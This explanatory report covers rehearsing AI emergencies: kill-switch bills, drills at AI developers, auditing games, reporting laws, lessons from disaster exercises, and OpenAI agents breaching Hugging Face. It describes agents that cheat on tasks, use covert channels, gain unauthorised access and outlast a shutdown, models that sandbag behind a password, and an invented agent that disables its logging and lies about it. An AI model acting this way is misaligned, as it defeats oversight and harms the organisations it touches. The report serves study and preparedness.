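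The bill has weaknesses. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing," so a company could claim the exclusion for an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test. DHS could reply that an escaped model is no longer in a test. DHS would act through the director of CISA, an agency that has lost staff. The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to carry out a shutdown, but not to rehearse one. When Lieu and Moran introduced it, Congress had not agreed on any federal framework for AI, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

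A more basic objection is that a company can carry out an order only on computers it controls. The order would stop a model running on the developer's own servers, even thousands of them, but not a copy that someone has downloaded or stolen, or one that the model has made elsewhere.

For that extreme case, the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three options that the United States might carry out alone, quickly and with worldwide effect.

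| Option | How it might help | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | The electromagnetic pulse damages electronics | Covering a tenth of the world's land could take about 150 explosions, buildings would shield many computers, and other countries might retaliate |
| Shutting down the internet | Copies of the AI can't spread or coordinate | The network has too many alternative routes, and people would also need it to respond |
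| Releasing other AI tools | They delete the rogue AI or use up its computing power | The tools are speculative and could themselves get out of control |

Vermeer concludes that none of them is likely to be reliable, and that governments should coordinate plans before a crisis and focus on preventing one. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data center, so it isn't evidence that those would fail. It supports the narrower claim that a government can't count on stopping an AI that has already spread around the world.

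A kill switch built into the chips could reach further. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that stop working without a valid license. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need to be harder to get around, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate. Chips already in use without the mechanism would keep running.

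Developers can probably stop the models they host, and a law could ensure that they can, but this ability is most useful before a model escapes. A slow decision would therefore be harmful for a government too. Officials would have the same reasons to delay as the duty manager, and the backlog from a shutdown would include the work of whole industries.

A company that uses AI but doesn't develop it can rehearse receiving such an order. Under the bill, the developer would have to notify users "to the extent practicable," so the insurer might first learn of the order when its agent stops answering. The developer would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would then have five days to decide, but the order would stay in force during that time. If the agent were off for all seven days, the insurer's 30 staff would fall 19,600 requests behind, and clearing the backlog would take almost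 nine more days.

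## Exercises at AI developers and what the law requires

An AI developer has more to rehearse than its customers do, because it may have to stop a model that millions of people use and then explain to a regulator what the model did. OpenAI and Anthropic promised in writing to practice for emergencies, but OpenAI has since given its drills a lower priority and Anthropic appears to have dropped its promise.

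### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), OpenAI planned to hold "safety drills" at least once a year. A Safety Advisory Group with members from across the company would call for them. The drills were meant to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies by working out in advance what the company would do by default. OpenAI also wanted to check that these defaults would hold up against "the pressures of our business or our culture."

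Few exercises test whether anyone at a developer can postpone a launch over a safety problem, though this is a good aim. Suppose an engineer finds a dangerous flaw the night before a product launch. A drill with only engineers would test whether they can describe the flaw. Including the executives who announced the launch date would also test whether anyone can postpone the launch.

In April 2025, OpenAI decided to "deprioritize safety drills" and concentrate on continuous red-teaming, in which people or software attack a system to find its weaknesses, according to the change log of its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI considered this approach more durable, which is plausible because a company can rerun an automated attack on every new model, while people forget a drill or change jobs. But red-teaming only shows whether an attacker can get past a safeguard, not whether anyone would withdraw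 the model afterward.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations. The document describes an incident response plan for AI safety, with procedures for rating an incident's severity, investigating it and reporting it to the authorities. The section on incidents mentions a possible retrospective after a real incident but no rehearsal beforehand. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the decision about drills apparently stands.

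After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI adopted a 30-minute rule on pausing flagged activity, which is the kind of default the drills were meant to produce. Nobody can know whether a drill would have led to this rule sooner, but drills are good at exposing a tendency to wait for proof.

Anthropic made a more specific promise in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. It promised to write procedures for several incident scenarios and to run exercises on them. The scenarios included pausing the training of a model that had become too capable for its existing safeguards, responding to a security incident involving a model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy of it), and responding to severe jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

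None of these scenarios is mainly about AI misalignment. Thieves and jailbreakers are people, and the pause in training is a response to a model's capabilities rather than its actions. The pause is probably also the hardest to rehearse honestly, because players in an exercise give up nothing by agreeing to it. A facilitator could at least make them name the contracts and launch dates that a two-week pause would affect.

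Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and version 3.4 has been in force since July. The governance section now contains eight measures, none of which requires exercises. The change log doesn't mention dropping the earlier promise to hold them. One of the eight measures is a roughly annual outside review of whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but a reviewer has no reason to ask about exercises that the policy doesn't require.

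Anthropic may well still run these exercises. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that the company's compliance plan for California's AI law covers how it would respond to a safety incident. Anthropic therefore has a response plan it could rehearse.

Anthropic's red-teaming, like OpenAI's, tests the safeguards and not the staff. The company aimed to find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal with an automated system in October 2026, almost three months early.

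### Rehearsing the day after

On October 9, 2026, Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) says the event they have in mind is most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The executives were mainly rehearsing the public and political revolt that would follow.

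The planners assumed that Democrats would move fast to shut down AI after gaining ground in the midterm elections, but would struggle because slowing the construction of AI infrastructure could hurt a fragile economy and nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded. The companies put much of their effort into educating members of Congress. They don't expect regulation to pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

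OpenAI told Curi that it runs "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, none of which it treats as inevitable. These sound like tabletop exercises. The statement gives no dates, scenarios or findings, so it is not evidence that OpenAI rehearses stopping a model. Anthropic declined to comment, which is no evidence either way. Several developers have also joined outside exercises, such as CISA's 2024 tabletop.

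Rehearsing the technical response to a disaster and rehearsing its political aftermath test different skills. Suppose criminals use a developer's model to shut down a regional power grid. In the technical exercise, engineers have to find the criminals' accounts, cut them off, save the logs and warn other utilities. In the political exercise, executives decide who will testify to Congress and which bill the company will support. A company that does very well in the political exercise could still take nine hours to find the accounts.

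A reasonable case for political planning is that legislators who write a law within weeks of a disaster will need technical advice, and developers know their own models best. But developers also have an interest in what the law requires. This makes it hard to separate their preparation from their attempts to persuade legislators, as with the companies that Lawson criticizes for rehearsing a cyberattack while lobbying Congress.

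The two exercises overlap in one area, what the company tells the public. An executive who announces on the second day that the criminals have lost access is relying on an engineer to have checked. In a combined exercise, the executives could make that announcement before the engineers find one more account that the criminals can still use.

### A blind search for the flawed model

Developers can also practice with a blind auditing game, in which one team deliberately builds a flaw into a model and another team has to find it without knowing what it is. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an early game that Anthropic ran. Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. The team that failed could only send the model questions, without access to its internal workings or training data.

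The UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic later ran a harder game, in which some of the models were harmless. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. If a model can sandbag, its developer may release it with too few safeguards.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. They trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organizers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three were decoys that performed normally. The red team could also give any model odd habits, such as using double negatives, to make it look suspicious.

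The investigators, also three or four people, had 160 person-hours for the first phase, about a week's work for four people. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second phase they had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. A referee judged the result. To win, the investigators had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and no more than 50% confident that any decoy was. They also had to support their accusations with evidence the referee could follow.

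They lost, classifying only one of the five models correctly in the first phase. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and accused all three decoys. A developer that acted on their report would have withdrawn three sound models and kept a flawed one in service. In the second phase they found the model they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score they would have got by accusing every model without examining any.

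In the game, the investigators found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full ability. This worked on every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the decoys too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. Similarly, Halden Power could restore its customer records without knowing who had changed them.

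The result is weak evidence of how often investigators would fail in general, because a single team examined only ten models, five of them in an easier practice game. The red team also trained the sandbagging in directly. Sandbagging that a model developed on its own might be easier to spot, particularly if the model reasoned about it in writing, or harder if the model adapted to the investigation.

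An auditing game has much of what a good exercise needs, including a time limit, a referee and a correct answer to compare with the investigators' conclusions. But it ends when the investigators hand in their report, and nobody has to act on it. A developer could extend the game by giving the report to the executives responsible for a launch and asking them to decide by the end of the day whether to go ahead. That would resemble the drill OpenAI had in mind in 2023, because the executives would have to weigh uncertain evidence against a commercial deadline.

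### Letting the government attack

A company that designs its own exercise can make it too easy. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes that the US government pay for regular exercises in which outside teams attack AI developers. It focuses on secret changes to a model, such as a hidden trigger that makes it write insecure code. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into a developer's systems, while specialist security firms would try to corrupt models on a separate test system.

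The proposed program would start with one or two volunteer companies. By the third year, the government could require developers with large federal contracts to take part. The precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools. The defenses were inadequate, and the findings helped bring about what later became US Cyber Command.

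Banerjee and Aarne separate the break-in from the corruption of the model because few teams are good at both. This is practical, but it doesn't test whether the developer's own staff can connect the break-in to odd model behavior that, in a real attack, might start months later. The organizers could test this afterward by giving the developer's investigators both sets of evidence, mixed with unrelated incidents.

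Under the proposal, the results would be classified so that attackers couldn't use them, and the other participating companies would receive only anonymized lessons. Secrecy seems right for the technical details, but the public wouldn't learn whether a particular developer had fixed the weaknesses found in the exercise.

### Exercise, plan or report?

Lawmakers can require an organization to rehearse for incidents, to have a plan for them, or only to report them. The new AI laws mostly require plans and reports. Of the rules in the table, only the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which applies to financial firms, clearly requires exercises.

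| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced AI models, with extra duties for large ones | A published plan, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue | A published plan, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of such models | Duties similar to those above, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
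| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models that sign it | A plan, and incident reports within two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU | Plans, incident reports, and tests of the plans at least once a year |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Anthropic noted in its summary of the bill that developers can be fined for breaking the commitments in their own published plans. This gives a company a reason to promise less. A company that promises two exercises a year and holds one may be fined, while a competitor that promised none does not face that risk.

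The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts New York's maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the threshold. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can confirm that a plan exists without seeing anyone use it, but could also ask for the after-action report from the plan's last rehearsal.

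The EU code allows two days for a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. A developer therefore has to classify an incident before it knows its deadline, and the classification is easy to get wrong under stress.

DORA is much closer to what an exercise planner would want. All but the smallest firms must test their continuity and recovery plans every year, including against cyberattacks. Authorities also select some firms for a simulated attack on their live systems, normally at least every three years. If the hypothetical insurer operated in the EU, it would have to test its plan for restoring the systems that pay claims. But DORA doesn't single out AI. The insurer could probably comply by rehearsing a data center failure, without ever considering an AI agent that keeps running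 and pays the wrong people.

The state laws also leave out most incidents a company is likely to face, because they focus on catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The 15-day deadline therefore probably didn't apply to the false tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

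ISACA's poll suggests that voluntary practice is not enough, which is a reason for the AI laws to require exercises too. But the company would choose the scenario, so a legal requirement could produce exercises that nobody can fail. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by specifying the task instead of the format. For example, a law might require a developer to show an auditor once a year how long it takes to withdraw a duplicate of its main model from service.

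### One incident, several deadlines

A developer can rehearse its reporting duties with one invented incident. In this example, the developer has more than $500 million in revenue and has signed the EU code. Its AI agent, which writes code for the company's own engineers, switches off part of the software that records its commands, then tells a reviewer that the software crashed.

| Story time | News | What the players must do |
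|---|---|---|
| Friday, 18:00 | Monitoring shows that the agent switched off the recording | Pause the agent, and write down when each legal deadline starts |
| Saturday, 11:00 | The agent also had a working login to a hospital's medication system | Decide whether anyone is in immediate danger |
| Monday, 09:00 | The engineers still disagree about the cause | Finish the New York report by 18:00 |
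| Thursday, 10:00 | An intruder used a contractor's password to copy the model's weights | Correct the New York report, and start on one for the EU |
| Saturday of the following week, 18:00 | The California deadline arrives | Have sent a report that agrees with the others, or explains why it doesn't |

If an incident happens at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody works on the report over the weekend, 63 of the 72 hours New York allows will have passed by 9 a.m. on Monday, leaving the players nine hours to write the report and get it approved. To make the exercise more realistic, the organizers can pick a real Friday evening, phone everyone who must approve the report, and record who answers.

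The players also have to decide whether the law covers the incident. Under SB 53, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts as a critical safety incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An engineer and a lawyer could easily disagree about whether an incident qualifies. The facilitator should let them argue, but the legal reporting period may already have begun.

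Players are also likely to disagree about when the reporting period began. If they count from Friday's alert, the New York report is due on Monday evening. If they count from when they formally conclude that the incident is reportable, and they do so on Sunday evening, it is due on Wednesday. A company's lawyer should check the wording of each law before the exercise. The evaluators should watch for players who put off the conclusion to gain time, much as the insurer's duty manager kept asking for another report.

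Saturday's news could create a much shorter deadline, because SB 53 gives the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The players don't yet know whether the agent used the hospital login. Calling the hospital right away is sensible whatever the law requires, since its staff can check the medication records and cancel the login.

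Thursday's news changes the apparent cause from misalignment to compromise, because the intruder may have told the agent to switch off the recording. It also starts the EU's five-day period for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, which ends the following Tuesday. By then the players are working on a report for each of three authorities, and different people may be writing them.

Two 90-minute sessions, a few days apart, would be enough for all this if the players write short drafts and send them only to the evaluators. When the evaluators compare the reports, they can accept differences between the New York and California versions, because the facts changed. But they should count it as a failure if the players wrote in Monday's report that the agent had acted on its own initiative, when they knew only that someone or something had used the agent's account to switch off the recording.

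## Whether exercises improve the real response

People usually leave an exercise feeling better prepared. It is much harder to find out whether they then handle a real emergency better, because major emergencies are rare and nobody can rerun one to see how people would have responded without the exercise.

### Confidence, knowledge and performance

The Kirkpatrick model, often used in health education, separates four kinds of evidence about training: whether participants liked it, what they learned, whether they behaved differently afterward, and whether the organization got better results. Much of the research on exercises covers only the first two.

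Vykopal and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on exercises in computing. Only three dealt with assessing participants, and only one offered a structured method, in which observers score players on qualities such as timeliness and accuracy. Six evaluated the exercise itself, mostly through discussions and surveys. The search covered a single database up to July 2023, so it may have missed better studies.

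Health care has more research. In *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises*, Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 29 papers and had "no doubt" that exercises are an excellent way to improve disaster planning and response. However, they also called for more rigorous evaluation, which is hard to reconcile with that certainty.

Many studies test knowledge. In *Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses*, nurses scored significantly higher after a tabletop program than before it, but a nurse can know that a patient needs isolating and still be unable to find a free room. Some tests are also too easy to be useful. In one program summarized in *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control*, 90% of participants got full marks.

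*Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* offers stronger evidence because assessors measured what people did. Four Swiss hospital pharmacies each went through two live exercises at least four months apart. They completed 69% of the expected actions in the first and 84% in the second, and the time to gather a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5. After the first exercise, three pharmacies wrote disaster plans and the fourth improved its existing plan.

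The study had no comparison group, so any improvement could have come from rehearsing, from an easier second scenario, or from staff learning what assessors look for. It also ended with another exercise rather than a real disaster.

### Disasters that governments had rehearsed

In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state and local agencies spent eight days planning for Hurricane Pam, an invented storm that floods New Orleans. The scenario predicted 67,000 deaths, failing hospital generators and hundreds of thousands of displaced people. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. It killed far fewer people than predicted, but much of the rest of the scenario was accurate.

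According to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of *Hurricane Katrina*, the report by the US Senate committee that investigated the response, FEMA found the original proposal too expensive. The planners therefore cut evacuation before landfall from the exercise, which witnesses said other studies had already covered. A follow-up session in September 2004 didn't take place because FEMA couldn't find $15,000 for travel, about 1% of what it eventually committed to the project. When officials finally discussed transport in July 2005, they wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers ready 50 hours before landfall, but no level of government arranged them.

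Parts of the draft plan did help. Rescue crews took thousands of people to dry ground, as the plan proposed, and medical staff used the triage stations it described. But many of those rescued waited days without food or water because nobody had transport to take them further. The committee concluded that the exercise had improved the response, but that officials had done too little with its lessons. State and local officials also credited the exercise with reducing the harm, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006).

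Exercise Cygnus rehearsed a flu pandemic in the UK in October 2016. Its report concluded that the country's preparedness was "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic." The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) found that 14 of the exercise's 22 lessons were still incomplete in June 2020, months into a real pandemic. The government had set up a board to make the improvements, but the work was already behind schedule by November 2018, when the board stopped meeting for a year while many officials prepared for the UK to leave the European Union without a deal.

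Completing all 22 fixes would still have left large gaps. Cygnus covered only flu, and players had no chance to practice stopping the virus from spreading. No British exercise before COVID-19 had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns. The Inquiry judged that the UK would have been "far better prepared" if it had held better exercises and acted on earlier ones.

The American case is weaker evidence of neglect. In August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a four-day exercise on a flu pandemic, with 12 states and 87 hospitals. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the department had no mechanism for directing other federal agencies and would need more than $10 billion immediately, and the country couldn't make enough masks, syringes or vaccines.

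HuffPost relayed a New York Times finding that the Trump administration did little about many of these lessons. Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded* adds that the planning took place many layers down in the bureaucracy and apparently never got enough attention from top officials. But US health officials learned of the outbreak on December 30, only 136 days after the exercise ended. That was too little time to build a mask industry, though officials might have settled who could give orders to whom. The majority report of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) makes the broader criticism that experts had warned for decades about gaps in planning.

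All three exercises are well known because a disaster followed. If an organization fixes a problem after an exercise and the next emergency goes well, there may be no inquiry to trace the success back to the exercise. These cases therefore can't show how often organizations ignore what they learn.

### Manchester in 2017

Exercise Socrates is the best example here of a rehearsal that helped. On March 29, 2017, health workers rehearsed an attack with 187 casualties, using a new plan that set in advance how many patients each hospital would receive, and found that the hospitals could cope. Responders used the same plan on May 22, when the Manchester Arena bombing killed 22 people, so ambulance controllers didn't have to phone around for space. One clinician said the exercise had taught them to keep operating theaters free for head injuries, and that this saved lives.

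Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all in Manchester, who had responded to terrorist attacks. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise gave their own training an average score of 3.61, compared with 3.06 among the other 50. This was the only significant difference across 18 measures. The two groups gave similar ratings to their own performance and to their organization's coordination.

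Skryabina and colleagues collected people's opinions of themselves and their employers, but call the results "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. In the survey, rehearsal was associated with more confidence in training but not with better performance. Several members of the research team also worked for Public Health England, which one interviewee said had helped test the plan.

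The survey may also have missed the main benefit, because comparing individuals can't detect an improvement that everyone shares. Staff who had skipped the exercise followed the same tested plan, and some worked beside colleagues who had taken part.

Of the 28 people who took part in Socrates, a live exercise, 24 said it had made a difference, compared with five of the 13 who had attended a tabletop exercise a week earlier. This is only weak evidence that live exercises work better, because some people attended both and the tabletop was mainly for commanders.

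The police had also rehearsed an attack, on a Manchester shopping center, in Exercise Winchester Accord in May 2016. The force duty officer, who runs the first stage of the police response, was overwhelmed. The public inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing called this a "significant missed opportunity" to prepare, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*. A year later, the duty officer on the night of the bombing also had too much to do. Greater Manchester Police has admitted that it did not act on what it learned from earlier exercises. The inquiry heard that the fire service was late in the exercise and again after the bombing, when firefighters took more than two hours to arrive, according to The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry*.

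Hospitals applied their lessons in less than eight weeks, whereas the police had a year and did not. This is not a controlled comparison, because the two had different jobs. Ambulance crews took part in Socrates, but the ambulance service still sent too few paramedics to the scene of the explosion, according to Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing*.

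### What four games can show

Some findings need only one exercise. For example, a single call is enough to show that an AI supplier's emergency number doesn't work. Findings about how people tend to behave need many more exercises.

All four groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency wanted a back channel to China, for example. Suppose that a proportion *p* of all similar groups would want one. If the groups are independent, the chance that four in a row do so is *p*⁴. The lowest rate that is still compatible with the result, by the usual 95% standard, comes from setting this chance to 5%:

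*p*⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47.

The true rate could therefore be as low as 47%. If ten groups out of ten agreed, the lower limit would be 74%, and it would take 59 out of 59 to reach 95%. A finding from one group in four is even less informative, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

Games run by one team with similar players aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. The same script and facilitator can push every group toward the same answer. A standard approximation for the number of independent games that *n* related ones are worth is

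*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between games, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they would all turn out the same. With a correlation of 0.5, four games are worth only 1.6, and the lower limit falls from 47% to roughly 15%. Nobody has measured the correlation for these exercises, so the figure only illustrates the size of the problem.

Running more games with the same team helps less than it seems. If the correlation between games were 0.2, the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, whose facilitators had also helped design it, would provide less evidence than five independent games. Even a thousand games wouldn't provide more than five independent ones. It would be better for another team to write and run its own version with different players. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* describes 31 exercises for health departments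 in 13 US states that partly did this. The players varied widely, but the exercises came from four related projects.

### How an exercise can mislead

Cygnus shows how much a designer's assumptions can limit what players learn. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends that outside experts challenge the plan for each exercise and ask "what if" questions. A company could ask someone who runs a different AI system to read its scenario and list what is missing. Planners can't include everything in one exercise, but they can change the assumptions in the next one. For Exercise Pegasus, a later national pandemic exercise, British officials replaced flu with an invented enterovirus, according to a statement to the UK Parliament.

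Players may also perform better in a tabletop exercise than they would under stress, because they are rested, they know that something will go wrong, and everyone they need is in the room. Failure is therefore more informative than success, as with Halden Power's stand-in for a misaligned agent, except when a player makes a careless choice because nothing is at stake. An unannounced live drill at an awkward hour deals with both the easy conditions and the carelessness better than a more dramatic script would.

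The organization paying for an exercise may want a particular result. A supplier of security tools benefits if players conclude that they need such tools, while an executive may want to report that everything went well. Two of HHS's main findings were that it needed more authority and more money. COVID-19 suggests these needs were real, but a department has reason to report such needs whether or not they are real. Organizers can reduce the influence of these interests by setting the criteria in advance, using outside evaluators and publishing the results.

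Exercise reports need a publication deadline. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* recommends that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. A minister told the House of Lords that the last phase of Pegasus would take place in summer 2026 and the report would follow in winter (Hansard, 2026), so the report may well miss the three-month target. However, the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* used early findings without waiting for the full report.

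False reassurance may be the most dangerous error, because it removes the pressure to fix anything. Matt Hancock, the UK's health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that he had found it "reassuring" to hear that a board was working on the lessons from Cygnus. In the US, a message dated December 9, 2019, at the front of HHS's report on Crimson Contagion, predicted that the commitment participants had shown would "translate into lives saved." An organization can guard against false reassurance by reporting how many fixes have passed a retest rather than how many exercises it has held.

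The Inquiry criticized British exercises at length but concluded that the advantages of major exercises outweigh their costs. It recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years.

### Measures of improvement

The hypothetical insurer, whose AI agent pays small claims, could track five measures from one live drill to the next.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
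|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the first wrong payment to the first report of a problem | Staff who expect a drill look harder |
| Time to escalate | From that report to the moment the duty manager learns of it | An unread email looks like an escalation |
| Time to stop | From that moment until no copy of the agent can make a payment | Staff may stop one copy and miss another |
| Time to notify | From the first report to an accurate notice reaching customers and regulators | A fast notice may be wrong |
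| Share of repairs completed | Repairs that passed a retest, divided by all repairs due | Easy repairs hide a difficult one |

By June 2020, the UK had completed eight of the 22 fixes identified in Exercise Cygnus, and it's unclear how many of those eight anyone had retested.

If a team never notices the problem, it has no time to record, and leaving that team out would make the average look better. The evaluators should count it as "not noticed within eight hours" and report the median. They should also count false alarms, because a team that suspends the agent after every odd email will record fast times but anger many customers.

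### A randomized test

Faster response times don't prove that the exercise caused the improvement, since the company may also have bought better monitoring or hired more people. A stronger test would choose at random which teams do the exercise.

An industry association could test whether these exercises help by recruiting response teams from many companies. Half would do a tabletop exercise about a misbehaving AI agent. The other half would do one of the same length about a data center fire, so that both groups got to know their colleagues and became used to exercises. Within three months, every team would face an unannounced live drill in which a scripted program misuses a duplicate agent's credentials. The drill should use a different story from the tabletop, and the evaluators timing the response should not know which teams had done the AI exercise. Afterward, the second group could do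 the AI exercise too.

Suppose 40% of unrehearsed teams stop the program within 30 minutes, and rehearsal raises this to 70%. The association would need about 40 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing average stopping times could take fewer teams, about 17 in each group if rehearsal shortens the average by one standard deviation, which would be a large effect.

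Manchester suggests two refinements. The association should assign whole companies to each group, because people who rehearse help colleagues who didn't, and a repair to a shared system benefits everyone who uses it. It could also add a third group that makes the repairs other companies found they needed but holds no AI exercise of its own. If that group did as well in the drill as the companies that rehearsed, most of the benefit would come from the repairs, and companies could get it more cheaply by sharing their findings.

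The timing of the drill matters too. One Manchester responder froze for a few minutes, then found the card listing their tasks and worked "like clockwork," but wasn't sure this would have happened six months after the exercise. Holding half the drills one month after the exercise and half six months after it would show how quickly the benefit fades.

A single company with six similar teams can run a rough version by choosing three at random to rehearse. If rehearsing makes no difference, those three will still take the top three places in the drill one time in 20.

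## What exercises show that tests of the model do not

Most of the evidence on whether exercises help comes from storms, pandemics and bombings. In July 2026, AI agents caused an emergency when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later published a timeline of what its staff had seen and decided. Readers can use it to consider whether a test of the model could have revealed each mistake, or only an exercise with the staff.

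The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a developer's incident plan has to cover its tests as well as its products.

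### Eight weeks of decisions

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an internal software service as a message board, although the agents were supposed to work alone. The team also saw agents using the internet without permission.

On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report. The staff may have reasoned that agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack.

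Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use of the service made it fail, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Responders found signs that someone or something had gained administrator control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and told the software's maker about the flaw. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, though two other groups at the company had already seen it. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and by July 8 agents had reached the internet again.

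The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement. Like the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency, the company did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

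OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realized the two incidents were the same. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, roughly ten days after the intrusion began.

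Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on July 19, more than five hours after the 12:03 alert. In the meantime, at 14:43, agents had obtained credentials that they used to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets. By July 23, staff had reported that everything running on the research model's family was shut down, but on July 29 they found another version still in use. The insurer's shutdown drill would test for the same oversight, because organizers leave one unlisted copy of the agent running.

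Almost everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate analysis, but OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to 13, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Their analysis therefore concentrates on the agents and starts after the decisions of May, June and July 5. More information may come out, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

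### What a test of the model could have revealed

OpenAI's investigation identified four tendencies behind the incident. The agents cheated on their tasks, rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated through channels they weren't supposed to use, and adopted goals from one another. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

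A model-level evaluation could have tested for all four tendencies. When OpenAI reviewed the records of one training run, it found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them and shared data they shouldn't have. It has since built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In early experiments, the model did this less than a hundredth as often when it ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products.

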